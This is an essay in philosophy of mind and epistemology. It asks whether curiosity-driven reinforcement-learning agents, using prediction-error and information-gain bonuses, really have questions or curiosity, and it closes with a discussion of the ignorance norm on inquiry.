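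If curiosity is about a question, changing the question should change what would satisfy it. A different random target would change every answer, yet one would expect the agent to look for the same unfamiliar rooms. Burda and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, one can read the error as a measure of uncertainty about a function that is zero everywhere, so the answer would be "zero" for every screen. A successor, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), samples the target's output from a normal distribution. The target then has no single fixed answer for each screen, but its output is still useful for exploration.

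A more charitable candidate for the agent's question is "What is over there?" But the bonus depends only on how unfamiliar something is, so it doesn't distinguish between possible answers, such as a torch and a laser gate that are equally unfamiliar. Perhaps the agent is curious about a place the way people are curious about dogs, with no particular question in mind. Haziza thinks that being curious about dogs means being curious about some question concerning them, since it would be incoherent to be curious about a game, for example, but not about any question to do with it. If he is right, seeking unfamiliar places isn't enough for curiosity about them.

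The choice of prediction problem also matters. Burda and colleagues kept the rest of their agent the same but had the predictor forecast the random features of the next screen from the current screen and the action, which is close to what Pathak and colleagues did. The agent's score on *Montezuma's Revenge* fell to 400, largely because random interference with its controls kept some outcomes unpredictable. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

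Recent work mostly uses the two methods as ingredients or points of comparison. *TABX* (2026), which presents a simulator for battles between teams of agents, uses random network distillation as its representative exploration method. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) gives a robot a bonus for the errors of both its vision model and its model of how the world changes. Other papers change what the agent is rewarded for. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), for example, rewards improvement in the agent's predictions instead of the size of its errors. This is closer to what we would expect from an agent with a rule question, since a person who wants to know how button B works cares about getting better at predicting it, not about being wrong.

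### One number for every question

Even if the forward-model agent has something like a question, the policy doesn't receive it. The program adds up 288 squared differences and gives the policy only the total, as the bonus for that situation. A bonus of 0.32 could come from an unexpected light, a strange door or small prediction errors about everything on the screen.

The number doesn't determine the agent's attitude either, because whether it encourages or discourages depends on how the rest of the program uses it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the error from random network distillation to keep a language model close to familiar kinds of output. A large error counts against an option there, although the error is calculated the same way as in a method for seeking out new things.

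The best reply is that people's rewards may be just as unspecific. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* cites evidence that, at least in primates, the same brain mechanisms underlie the reward value of new information and of other things. If so, the pleasure of finding out who won a game may no more contain the question "Who won?" than the bonus does, and the question must come from elsewhere in the person's mind. We should then ask whether the bonus depends systematically on something with a question-like structure, and for the forward-model agent it does. Pathak and colleagues checked this by replacing the bonus with random numbers from several distributions, and none of those agents reached the vest.

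But the reply moves the question away from the part of the agent that acts. Suppose a girl's uncle gives her a sweet whenever she shows him something he didn't expect, with bigger sweets for bigger surprises. She will become good at finding things that surprise him, but she may have no idea what he expected, or even that he expected anything. She would have learned the same things from anyone who gave her the same sweets on the same occasions. If anyone has a question, it is the uncle. The policy is in the girl's position, and the forward model is in the uncle's.

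A person's mind presumably has parts too, and we don't say that her curiosity belongs only to the part that formed the expectation. But other parts of her mind can normally use the question, for example to ask a friend or to notice that a newspaper would answer it. In the two agents here, the part that predicts passes only the number to the part that acts.

### Paid after the answer

A program can give an agent a bonus for observing something only after the agent has observed it, when it is no longer new, whereas curiosity normally comes before the answer. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) call this problem reactivity in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*.

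They separate the situation that makes someone curious from the one that satisfies the curiosity. In their example, the reader of a detective story learns that there is a splash of dark fluid on a white wall and wonders how it got there. She has a question until the next page, where a waiter explains that two clergymen threw soup at the wall. If the first page had contained the explanation, she would never have become curious. In the forward-model agent, the screen that proves the prediction wrong also reveals the right answer, so there is no interval in which the agent has noticed that it doesn't know. The agent makes its prediction earlier, but, as button B shows, that prediction includes no sign of doubt.

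Curiosity can lead someone to repeat an experience that left a question open. Ady and colleagues imagine a shopper who hears an odd noise as she steps on a floorboard and steps on it again to find out whether she caused it. The same kind of event first makes her curious and then satisfies her curiosity. They point out that she couldn't tell from the first noise that her step was the cause. An agent that returns to a spot where it got a bonus could be in a similar position, but nothing in the bonus distinguishes returning to check something from returning because the spot gave a large bonus last time.

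The strongest reply to the timing difficulty appeals to the agent's value estimate instead of the bonus. After a few surprising presses of button B, the agent's value estimate for the next press is high before it presses. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes the error in random network distillation as a local signal of novelty, and the value estimate as a prediction of how much novelty the agent will go on to find. That prediction looks much more like curiosity than a bonus that arrives after the press.

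Burda and colleagues give the example of a player, Alice, who is trying a difficult jump that might take her to a secret room. If she fails, the game ends, but that doesn't matter much to her curiosity because she can start again and still find the room. They therefore had the agent count bonuses it might earn in later games as well as in the current one. Among agents trained with only the bonus, those that counted later bonuses found more rooms than those that didn't.

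The reply has limits, because the value estimate learns from bonuses the agent has already received. It will be high for places that resemble earlier surprises, but by then the surprises may have worn off. Burda and colleagues faced this problem when they ran 128 copies of the game at once. They expected the extra experience to help the policy adapt to bonuses that don't last, but a predictor that also learned faster could have cancelled the benefit. So they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the data. How long the agent keeps seeking out a place therefore depends partly on how fast the designers let the predictor learn.

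Alice's case differs in that her suspicion is about a particular secret room, not about how rewarding difficult jumps are on average. An agent's value estimate for the jump can be high even if nothing in the agent represents what might be on the other side. Ady and colleagues therefore favour agents that plan how to get a particular piece of information. They also cite Yasui (2020), who found that agents tended to explore much better when the program added the bonus to the value estimate instead of the reward. This gives the agent a reason to go somewhere before it has received a bonus for going there, but the agent still has no question about the place.

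### Where the attitude could be

The bonus, the value estimate and the trained policy each have some claim to be the agent's curiosity, but they can differ. The bonus is the most closely connected to the answers, but the agent receives it only after reaching an answer, so it can't move the agent towards that answer. The value estimate steers the agent beforehand, but it predicts only an amount of reward.

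Burda and colleagues' agent has a separate forecast of future novelty. It learns one value estimate for the bonus and another for the game's reward, and adds them together. The version in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* has a single estimate for everything, so nothing in it corresponds to an interest in novelty alone. When Burda and colleagues compared the two arrangements, counting only rewards within a single game, the combined estimate did slightly better. If curiosity had to be a separate state, whether an agent was curious could depend on a design choice that hardly affects what it does.

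The policy can also explore without a bonus. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with only the bonus as reward, then ran the policy on other levels without further learning. On the third level it covered an average distance of 319. An agent trained there from scratch covered only 12, or 42 after more than three times as much training. When the experienced agent kept learning from the bonus on that level, its average fell to 98. It reached a point it couldn't get past, earned almost no bonus because it had already learned about everything before that point, and gradually lost its skills. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. The frozen policy covered only 32 on the second level, which is set at night and looks very different.

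On the third level, the agent explored best when it was getting no bonus. If its curiosity is the bonus, it explored without curiosity, and if its curiosity is the policy, it stayed curious without anything that could count as learning an answer, apart from what the network's short-term memory holds during a game. One might call the policy a standing disposition. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* distinguishes an episode of curiosity from a general tendency to be curious, just as someone can be afraid of dogs even while asleep. But someone with that fear feels it when she meets a dog. Likewise, the frozen policy would need to have episodes of curiosity, not just habits of movement that were once rewarded.

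The motoric account still fits these agents best, with the value estimate making investigative actions attractive, but it mismatches them in two ways. First, an animal's signal of ignorance immediately triggers the urge to investigate. Neither of the two agents passes the current error to the policy, so an unfamiliar object makes the agent stay and look only if its past training happens to have that effect. Second, the animal's reward comes from learning, whereas the agent's reward is the size of the error, whether or not it learns anything.

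The question-content account requires a single state that both contains the question and moves the creature, but the forward-model agent divides these roles between different parts. Its encoder and forward model provide something like a question about what an action will do, and its value estimate and policy provide the motivation. A defender could argue that these parts form a single state because the forward model's errors shaped the policy. But the girl and her uncle don't share a state of curiosity just because his surprises shaped her habits. The defender's argument would also make an agent trained with random network distillation curious about the output of a random network, which seems a good reason to reject it.

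Both agents' policies seek out errors, which is awkward for the desire-to-know account. Haziza's standard, which looks at what a creature can detect and bring about, suggests that the policy has a desire to be wrong. Nagel's version of the account, which rests on learning from surprise, handles this better. The forward model usually learns from its errors, so an agent that pursues them is also pursuing knowledge of how its actions work. It even pursues this knowledge for its own sake, in the sense that the bonus counts directly in its calculations, although the designer added the bonus to help with the task. But surprise doesn't reliably lead to learning in these agents, because a predictor that makes a single guess gives the agent no way to tell which surprises it could learn from.

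## Information-gain bonuses and the set of possible answers

An information-gain bonus equals the reduction in an agent's uncertainty, so the agent gets no bonus for a surprise that teaches it nothing. Uncertainty is always about something, so somebody has to list the possibilities before a program can compute the bonus. This list closely resembles a question as Hamblin and his successors understand questions, which makes the information-gain bonus a better candidate for question content than the prediction-error bonus.

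### Entropy and expected information gain

Suppose a question has several possible answers, exactly one of which is true, and someone gives each answer a probability. Learning an answer with probability p brings log₂(1/p) bits of information. That is 1 bit for an answer with probability 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 0.415 bits for 3/4. The entropy of the question is the average over its answers, weighted by their probabilities:

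H(Q) = Σ P(q) log₂(1/P(q))

Q is the question, q stands for each possible answer in turn, and Σ means adding up the results. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, the entropy is (3/4 × 0.415) + (1/4 × 2) = 0.811 bits, which is lower because the result is easier to guess. Entropy is zero only when one answer has a probability of 1.

The expected information gain of an observation is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

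IG = H(Q) − Σ P(o) H(Q | o)

Here o is a possible result of the observation, and H(Q | o) is the uncertainty left after seeing it. The formula uses an average because a single observation can leave someone less certain. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that a button is fair, meaning that it gives green half the time, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it always gives green. A green light raises that chance to 18 percent, and your entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.684 bits. A red light would cut your entropy to zero. On average, it falls by 0.093 bits. Claude Shannon, who introduced the measure in 1948, proved that an observation can never raise entropy on average.

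Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took Shannon's measure, which came from work on sending messages, and applied it to experiments, where the possibilities are the values some unknown quantity might have. He had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. This is close to Haziza's requirement that a curious person want knowledge for its own sake. The person who needs medicine and wants to know whether the pharmacy is open does have a decision to make. An answer is worth as much to her as it would improve that decision, so it is worth nothing if she would walk to the pharmacy either way.

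The two measures agree in a special case that van Rooy describes in *Utility, informativity and protocols*, using a result José-Miguel Bernardo published in 1979. Suppose a weather forecaster is paid according to the probability she gave to the weather that occurred, and she does best by reporting her real opinion. Bernardo showed that the payment must depend on the logarithm of that probability. The value to her of any observation is then, up to a constant, its expected information gain. So information gain measures what an observation is worth to someone who cares only about being right on one question.

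### Dividing up the possibilities

Hamblin proposed in 1958 that knowing what counts as an answer is equivalent to knowing the question. Groenendijk and Stokhof model a question as a partition of the ways the world might be, with two of them in the same cell if the complete answer to the question is the same in both.

*Comparing Questions and Answers* (Van Rooij 2009, the same author under another spelling) illustrates this with three people, John, Mary and Sue, each of whom is either sick or well, which makes eight possibilities. "Is John sick?" divides them into two cells of four, and "Who of John and Mary is sick?" divides them into four cells of two. The second question is finer, meaning that anyone who can answer it can also answer the first. "John is sick" is a partial answer to the second question, since it rules out two of the four cells. "Sue is sick" rules out half of the eight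 possibilities but leaves one in each of the four cells, so it doesn't help answer that question.

Van Rooij then adds probabilities. If the eight possibilities are equally likely, "Who of John and Mary is sick?" has an entropy of 2 bits. "John is sick" reduces it to 1 bit, while "Sue is sick" leaves it at 2, even though that statement also carries 1 bit of information. Probabilities also let him assign a value to an answer like "most probably not", which makes one cell more likely than another without ruling any out.

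The cells depend on what the person already knows. In one of his examples, someone asks for the official languages of Belgium and is told that they are those of its major neighbours. This answers the question only for a person who knows what people speak in France, Germany and the Netherlands. If a person's knowledge leaves only one cell, the entropy is zero and she has nothing left to find out.

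Entropy is defined over answers that exclude each other, and some questions don't have such answers. A person who wants to know where to buy an Italian newspaper needs the name of only one shop, and "this shop" and "that shop" can both be correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer theory, inquisitive semantics, which counts anything that resolves the issue as an answer and allows answers to overlap. To compute an ordinary information gain, one would have to replace the newspaper question with "Which shops sell Italian newspapers, and which don't?" An agent with a bonus for information about that question would keep checking shops after a person would have stopped.

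### One press of button B

Suppose someone is about to press button B for the first time and thinks every proportion of green results, from 0 to 1, is equally likely.

She might ask, "Which colour will I get now?" Green and red are equally likely given what she knows, so the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to zero once she sees the light, whichever colour it is, so the press gives her 1 bit of information.

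Now suppose that the manufacturer has told her that the button is either fair or always green, with even odds, and she asks which it is. The entropy is again 1 bit. The probability of a green light is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If the light is green, the probability that the button always gives green is (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3, and the entropy falls to 0.918 bits. If the light is red, the button must be fair, and the entropy is zero. The average entropy afterwards is 3/4 × 0.918 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.689 bits, so she expects to gain 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits from the press.

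Finally, the person who thinks every proportion equally likely might ask for the exact probability of green. That question has infinitely many possible answers, so we can sort them into a hundred equal bands, from 0–1 percent to 99–100 percent. The entropy is then log₂ 100 = 6.644 bits. After a green light, the probability of each band is proportional to how often a button in that band gives green, so the bands around 90 percent become about nine times as likely as those around 10 percent, and the entropy falls to 6.365 bits. A red light mirrors these probabilities and leaves the same entropy. Either way, the press gives her about 0.279 bits of information. Finer bands would raise both entropies but leave the difference at about 0.279 bits.

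One press has three values because she has asked three questions. Its value also depends on what she believes beforehand. The person who trusts the manufacturer expects green three times in four, so for her the colour question is worth 0.811 bits instead of 1. Of that, 0.311 bits is information about the rule. The other 0.5 comes from the even chance that the button is fair, since even someone who knows the rule can't predict a fair button's colour. For the person who started with no idea, 0.279 of the 1 bit is information about the rule, and the other 0.721 is uncertainty that knowing the rule wouldn't remove.

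*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) defines its bonus with this subtraction, as the expected surprise of the next state minus the irreducible part. An agent with this bonus looks for surprises that its model could learn to explain.

The question can also be what the press after this one will show. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) distinguish the information a sample gives about an unknown quantity from the information it gives about the next observation. For the person with no idea about the button, the first press gives only 0.082 bits about the colour of the second light, since a green light raises the chance of another green from 1/2 to 2/3.

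Engineers use "information gain" for more than one of these quantities. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the term can refer to what an agent learns about the current state of the world or about the settings of its model. If the state is the face a fair die shows, every throw gives the agent log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits, however well it knows the die. The paper calls this problem "camping on a toy".

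### VIME and its successors

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, made the rule question the basis of a bonus for agents that control simulated machines. They trace the idea to work from 1995. Like the forward-model agent, theirs has a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The difference is that it doesn't commit to one setting of the network's weights. It keeps a probability distribution over settings, each of which is a hypothesis about how the environment works. After every action the agent updates the distribution, so that settings which predicted the new state well gain probability. The bonus measures how far the distribution moved:

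rₜ = η D_KL[ p(θ | ξₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ‖ p(θ | ξₜ) ]

Here θ is a setting of the weights, ξₜ is the agent's experience so far, aₜ is the action, sₜ₊₁ is the new state and η is a scaling factor. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, under the new beliefs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It is zero if the beliefs have not changed and is never negative.

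For the fair-or-always-green button, a red light doubles the probability of "fair", from 1/2 to 1, and gives a bonus of 1 bit. A green light gives (2/3) log₂(4/3) + (1/3) log₂(2/3) = 0.082 bits. Weighted by the probability of each colour, the average bonus is 3/4 × 0.082 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.311 bits, which equals the expected information gain.

No one can do this calculation exactly for a neural network of any considerable size, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate it. They give each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a spread, and the program estimates how much a single observation would shift and narrow the curves. It then divides the result by a typical recent value, so the bonus reflects whether an observation changed the agent's beliefs more than usual.

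The experiments with VIME used tasks with very rare rewards. In one, a car in a valley gets a reward only when it escapes, and in another, a running robot gets one only after moving five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached these goals. Agents given a bonus for prediction error also did poorly, but VIME agents reached the goal in most cases.

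VIME's agent still receives its bonus after the observation, which is the timing problem that Ady and colleagues raised. But an agent can work out its expected information gain beforehand, which it can't do with its error. Similarly, a person can know how unsure she is before she learns how wrong her guess was.

Newer methods use this. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on short sequences, about 15 steps long, simulated by the agent's own model, and rewards it for reaching informative situations in them. It represents the agent's uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks that separately learn the same prediction task. Where the networks disagree, the agent has something to learn. If a lamp is random, the networks should all settle on the same average, so the agent gets little reward for watching it.

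They also subtract what the agent would already have learned from earlier steps in the sequence, so that planning to press the same unfamiliar button ten times isn't worth ten times as much as pressing it once. They tried the method on twelve tasks, some with a random distraction in view that changed when the agent acted. In mazes with the distraction, the methods without an ensemble almost never succeeded, while theirs kept succeeding. In one maze without the distraction, though, a rival method that seeks out varied states had roughly twice as many successes as theirs.

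Designers can also reward much more specific information. In *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), an agent called HORIZON plays a series of matches in which it can't see everything. Its bonus is a weighted sum of the reductions in its entropy about the game's hidden settings and about where certain relics are. Both weights decline from match to match on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent has learned.

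HORIZON's bonus is a difference in entropy, so it can be negative. In the earlier example, where you are 90 percent sure that a button is fair and then see green, a bonus of HORIZON's type would be −0.215 bits, because you became less certain. A bonus of VIME's type would be +0.044 bits, because your beliefs changed. The two types have the same expected value, but only VIME's rewards a discovery that makes you less certain.

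### Does the agent have the question?

The main reason for saying that these agents have questions is that changing the question, by changing the set of possible answers, changes how they act. An agent rewarded for information about the colour of each press has reason to stay at button B forever, while one rewarded for information about B's rule gradually loses its reason to press B. With random network distillation, by contrast, one can replace the target with another and expect the agent to look for the same unfamiliar rooms.

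The bonus also does well on the three tests. Its size differs for a complete answer, a partial answer and an irrelevant fact, and it gives an agent that already knows A's rule a reason to press B. Defining it requires first fixing a set of possible answers. If Hamblin was right that knowing what counts as an answer is knowing the question, it's hard to see what more the agent could need.

However, Hamblin's principle may be too strong. *Hamblins zweites Fragen-Postulat aus inferentialistischer Sicht* (2014) argues that the principle holds only for a question's propositional content, and that understanding a question is a matter of degree. If so, an agent could have the right set of answers but understand the question only slightly.

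Expected information gain is symmetrical, as van Rooy notes. A press of the fair-or-always-green button gives 0.311 bits about the rule, and learning the rule would give 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the next colour. We therefore can't tell from the size of the bonus alone which is the question and which is the evidence. We can tell from the agent's beliefs. It observes colours and keeps beliefs about rules, so its question is about the rule.

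### The designer's choice of answers

Someone can have a question that another person chose. An employee whose boss sends him to count the stairs has the question "How many stairs are there?" So the designer's choice of the set of possible answers doesn't show that the question belongs to the designer rather than the machine.

A better version of the objection is that the agent can't consider answers outside the set. Suppose a third button strictly alternates between green and red, but the agent only considers rules that give each press the same independent probability of green. After many presses, it will be almost certain that this probability is one half and will expect to learn almost nothing more. It will never be able to predict a press, even though the button is completely predictable. The proof in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses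 of this type fade to zero assumes that the true rule is in the set. A person who saw green, red, green, red would soon notice the pattern and stop assuming that the presses were independent, much as someone who asks who won a game can find out that it never took place. People can't consider rules they have no means of representing either, but they can often extend the set of answers they are considering, which an agent with a fixed model can't do.

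Designers sometimes change the set of possible answers for reasons that have nothing to do with what the agent might want to know. With an ensemble of eight networks, the agent's question is which one describes its surroundings, and three bits are enough to answer it. Joseph and colleagues point out that a single observation could provide all the available information and leave no reward for later steps. They replaced the measure with one that isn't capped so low, and they acknowledge that it is no longer a strict bound on information gain. This was sensible engineering, but it suggests that finding out which network is right was never really the goal.

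### Beliefs that move the wrong way

VIME's agent earns a bonus for any change in its beliefs, including a change for the worse. Suppose button B, which is fair, happens to give five greens in a row. An agent that considers only "fair" and "always green", with even odds at the start, will then be 97 percent sure of the wrong answer. It will have earned 0.22 bits in bonuses of VIME's type, or 0.80 bits if the bonus is a drop in entropy, like HORIZON's. If the sixth light is red, the agent learns the truth and earns 5.04 bits with VIME's type of bonus, but 0.20 with the entropy type. The entropy type therefore gives the agent four times as much for becoming convinced of the wrong answer as for discovering its mistake.

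This matters for the desire-to-know account, on which a mistaken conviction doesn't satisfy curiosity. However, the program can learn the truth only from the lights, and the same is true of a person. Someone who saw five greens would also become confident and be wrong. Whitcomb's distinction between satisfying curiosity and only seeming to satisfy it applies equally to the program and the person.

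A critic could still say that the agent aims to change its mind, or to become certain, rather than to find the truth. But an agent that updates its beliefs properly can't expect to become more certain except by following the evidence, so these aims lead to the same actions. This reply seems right for exact calculations but less secure for the approximations that real agents use.

### One very large question

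For the running robot, VIME's model takes in 20 numbers that describe the robot and 6 that describe its action, and passes them through two layers of 64 units. The model has about 7,000 weights. The agent gets a bonus for learning anything about any of them, but it would be odd to say that it is curious about any particular weight.

Defenders can reply that the agent has one very large question, something like "How does this world work?" Van Rooij's framework allows questions of any size. The largest divides the possibilities so finely that each cell contains just one way the world might be, and anyone who could answer it could answer every question. VIME's question is smaller, since it concerns only how states and actions lead to new states. The agent in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* is also uncertain about rewards, so it has a different large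 question.

The weights themselves make poor answers. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but none of the predictions. No observation could distinguish the two settings, so the agent could never completely answer "Which weights are right?" It is better to put settings that make the same predictions in one cell. The question then becomes "What will happen, in any situation, if I do any given thing?", which is at least about the world.

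A harder problem is that almost everything about the box is relevant to such a broad question. Suppose the box has a thousand more buttons, each with a fixed colour that is equally likely to be green or red. The first press of each new button gives 1 bit, and the first press of the fair-or-always-green button gives 0.311, so an agent that always picks the largest gain will press all thousand before it touches that one. A person who asked how the box works would probably lose patience long before then, because she would want an explanation, such as how the buttons connect to the lamp, rather than a list of colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats why-questions, which ask for explanations, separately from the questions that the theory of cells describes, and "How does this work?" seems closer to a why-question.

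The reply is more convincing when the set of possible answers is small and the answers mean something to us. It is natural to say that HORIZON has the question "Where are the relics?", because its beliefs are about places on a map and it gains by narrowing them down.

Even then, the part of the agent that acts may not have access to the question. VIME's policy, like the forward-model agent's, receives only a number, so it is in the position of the girl whose uncle gives her sweets. If the agent's model learned B's rule from a recording, the policy would keep pressing B out of habit for a while. An agent that plans, by contrast, uses its model to simulate possible courses of action and scores each one partly by the information it expects to gain. If that agent learned B's rule from a recording, it would expect no information from pressing B the next time it planned, and it could turn to something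 else at once.

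## The ignorance norm and the case against it

Philosophers who accept the ignorance norm think that someone who keeps investigating a question after she has found the answer is making a mistake, even if she has nothing better to do with her time. Their opponents reply that sensible people often investigate things they already know, and that obeying the norm would make them less careful.

### From odd sentences to a norm

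Friedman (2017) gives the best-known defence of the norm in *Why Suspend Judging?*. Her version is that if someone knows the complete answer to a question at a certain time, she ought not to have an interrogative attitude towards the question at that time. These attitudes include wondering, being curious, investigating and deliberating. Friedman compares having such an attitude to having the question on a research agenda, which makes someone alert to relevant information even while she is busy with other things.

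She starts from familiar odd sentences such as "I know whether Bob went to the party, but I wonder whether he went". "Bob went to the party, but I wonder whether he went" sounds at least as bad, even though it doesn't mention knowledge. If people should assert only what they know, the speaker still presents herself as knowing that Bob went.

On one diagnosis, the odd sentences are contradictions because nobody can know something and wonder about it at the same time. The philosopher Jason Stanley has claimed that anyone who wonders who went to a party certainly doesn't know who went. Friedman rejects this diagnosis because people can wonder about something they know but temporarily can't recall. Her colleague Alice told her last month that she would be on leave in Paris this term. Yesterday Friedman couldn't remember the conversation and wondered why Alice had missed a talk. Today she remembers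 without having been told again, so she must have known the answer while she was wondering. Someone may likewise spend twenty minutes wondering where her keys are before she recalls that she put them in her tennis bag.

If someone can wonder about a question while knowing the answer, something other than impossibility must be wrong with doing so. Friedman notices that when she remembers about Paris, she realises she was confused and had no need to wonder. Reports about other people, such as "She's wondering whether Bob went, but she knows he went", also sound less bad than the first-person versions. They seem to describe somebody in a muddle, whereas a real contradiction would sound just as bad in the third person.

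According to Friedman, a person who knows the answer to a question and still wonders about it treats a closed question as open. She makes this more precise with the idea of suspending judgment, which means taking a neutral attitude towards a question, not just lacking an opinion as a stone does. She argues that every interrogative attitude involves suspending judgment. Because knowing something involves believing it, a person who knows and wonders both believes an answer and is neutral on the question. This is much like believing that a shop is open and also believing that it is closed. People do end up with conflicting beliefs, usually without noticing, but we still count the conflict as a fault.

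The appeal to neutrality is the weakest step. Archer (2018), in *Wondering about What You Know*, points out that someone can naturally say she is wondering whether the bank is open and believes it is, but isn't sure. If wondering required neutrality, she would be admitting to a conflict, and she doesn't seem to be. But the norm doesn't need this step. A person can lean towards an answer and still treat the question as open, but it is harder to see how she could do so while aware that she knows the answer.

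Archer also notes that the odd sentences sound wrong even when the speaker is mistaken in claiming to know the answer. The oddness comes from what she claims about herself. So the sentences are good evidence that we regard the combination as a fault, but they aren't evidence about whether it is still a fault in people who are unaware of it.

### Which of the two has to go

A norm against being curious about a question while knowing its answer can forbid only the combination, just as "Don't drink and drive" leaves you to choose which of the two to give up. Friedman's version instead tells a person who knows the answer not to be curious. Haziza uses a version that forbids only the combination, and Friedman writes that this would serve her purposes just as well.

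The two versions of the norm differ in some cases. Suppose a woman has read a detective novel and is curious about the ending again, although she knows it. She takes a pill that makes her forget the last chapter. If the norm forbids only the combination of knowing and being curious, she has fully complied with it. If the norm forbids curiosity in people who know, she ought to have dropped her curiosity, and the pill ended that obligation without her meeting it.

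Most of us would think she gave up the wrong thing. But the conflict between her attitudes doesn't show this, just as a conflict between two beliefs about a shop doesn't show which is false. To explain why she should have given up her curiosity instead, a defender of the norm needs to add a claim, such as that the purpose of her curiosity was to gain the knowledge.

### The forgotten keys

Friedman uses cases of forgetting to show that the norm forbids something possible. Archer thinks they show instead that the norm is false. Haziza sets out the objection as a dilemma. If a person can access her knowledge of the answer, she can't wonder about the question, so the norm forbids something nobody can do. If she can't access it, she can wonder, but there may be nothing wrong with doing so.

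Beth, as Archer calls the woman who lost her keys, can often jog her memory by wondering where she put them, and that may be the only way to jog it. She might also ask an observant friend who was with her all day, confident that she would remember eventually but wanting to save time. Asking seems reasonable, even though she is inquiring into something she knows.

A defender of the norm could say that Beth's position is at least less than ideal. Archer replies that her only failing is forgetting something, a psychological lapse, and that trying to correct it isn't a further failing. Similarly, someone who hurts a friend's feelings may have done wrong, but she doesn't do wrong again by apologising.

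Sapir and van Elswyk (2021), in *Hedging and the ignorance norm on inquiry*, answer by distinguishing between complying with a norm and having good reason to think that one complies. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella from a stand because it looks exactly like her own has taken what isn't hers, but we don't blame her. Likewise, if Beth reasonably but wrongly believes that she doesn't know where her keys are, she breaches the norm but has an excuse. Sapir and van Elswyk call this well-intentioned inquiry. Conversely, a person who inquires while reasonably but wrongly believing that she already knows does something improper, even though she doesn't strictly breach the norm.

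This reply covers the ordinary case, but not one where Beth says to herself, "I know where they are, I just can't think of it." As Haziza notes, she doesn't believe that she is ignorant, so she can't use that belief as an excuse. Friedman would say that Beth isn't really wondering where the keys are, but trying to recall an answer she thinks is in her memory. That sounds right while she is searching her memory, but not once she asks her friend, because she is then asking where her keys are in the ordinary way.

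The best defence of the norm is that Beth breaches it and is right to do so. Friedman claims only that there is always something inappropriate about inquiring while knowing, not that it is always wrong all things considered. She also allows that working an answer out again can take less effort than recalling it. Archer would reply that if Beth does nothing irrational, immoral or imprudent, the norm is more like a suggestion.

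Friedman argues that a norm forbidding inquiry only when a person is aware that she knows the answer would be hard to explain without the stronger norm against inquiring while knowing. If there were nothing wrong with inquiring while knowing, a person who became aware that she was doing it would only have learned that she was doing something permissible.

This is a good argument, but it may prove less than Friedman needs. Suppose a man buys milk without realising that there is plenty in the fridge. If he had known, buying more would have been silly because he didn't need any, which was true all along. But we wouldn't say that he ought not to have bought it, given what he had to go on. Similarly, the fact that Beth already has the answer may explain why inquiring would be pointless if she realised she had it, without making her actual inquiry a fault.

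### Checking a locked door

People whose knowledge is perfectly accessible are a harder test for the norm. Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, describes Deming, who knows she locked her door but walks back and tries to open it, just to be sure. A student solves an equation, comes to know that x is 15, and at the end of the exam puts 15 back into the equation to check. Scientists who know from light microscopes that blood platelets contain structures called dense bodies look for them again with an electron microscope, because the two methods could go wrong in different ways.

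All of them seem to be acting sensibly, and the student and the scientists seem to deserve praise. According to Woodard, a person who knows something can still gain certainty, better evidence, or the knowledge that she knows, and can make her belief more likely to survive later doubts. Anyone who denies this must hold that knowledge already requires all of these things, in which case people would know very little. Woodard sets aside cases where someone checks without really inquiring, such as a woman who is certain she bought cinema tickets but looks up the confirmation to calm an anxious friend.

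Arianna Falbo has argued similarly, and both philosophers think that such checking is real inquiry into something the person knows. Friedman replies that her norm implies only that checking is inappropriate in some respect, so Deming may still be right to go back. She also thinks the ignorance norm is needed to explain what people who check incessantly are doing wrong. She adds that if a checker stops believing the door is locked, the checker no longer knows it, so the norm doesn't apply during the check.

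This last reply fits many cases. A woman who remembers halfway to the station that her laptop is on the kitchen table may well lose her confidence that the door is locked and regain it when she tries the handle. Woodard objects that careful people would then lose knowledge that careless people keep, which seems unfair. That is not a strong objection, because the loss is temporary, just as someone who unpacks a suitcase to check for her passport has a less tidy suitcase for a while. A better objection is that the student need not have doubted her answer, since she was checking because students do that at the end of an exam.

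A defender could also say that the checkers are asking a different question, such as "Do I know that the door is locked?" Woodard replies that this confuses a person's reason for checking with what she is checking. Deming may want to know that she knows, but she does that by finding out whether the door is locked. It is hard to think of any question the student could be asking except whether x is 15.

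Woodard's linguistic evidence is that sentences like "I know I locked the door, but I'm double-checking, just to be sure" sound fine. People double-check or confirm *that* something is so, and Woodard concludes that one can inquire without having an interrogative attitude. Haziza replies that double-checking is still directed at a question. If Deming finds the door unlocked, her inquiry is over because she has found out whether it was locked, even though she hasn't confirmed that it was.

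Even if Woodard is right, the cases count against a norm on inquiry more than against a norm on curiosity. "I know I locked the door, but I'm curious whether I did, just to be sure" still sounds wrong. Deming is being careful, and nothing in the story suggests she is curious. The desire-to-know account explains the difference, because it holds that knowledge satisfies curiosity, so someone who wants more certainty than knowledge requires wants something else. One can therefore accept that people are allowed to double-check what they know and still hold that they ought not to be curious about it.

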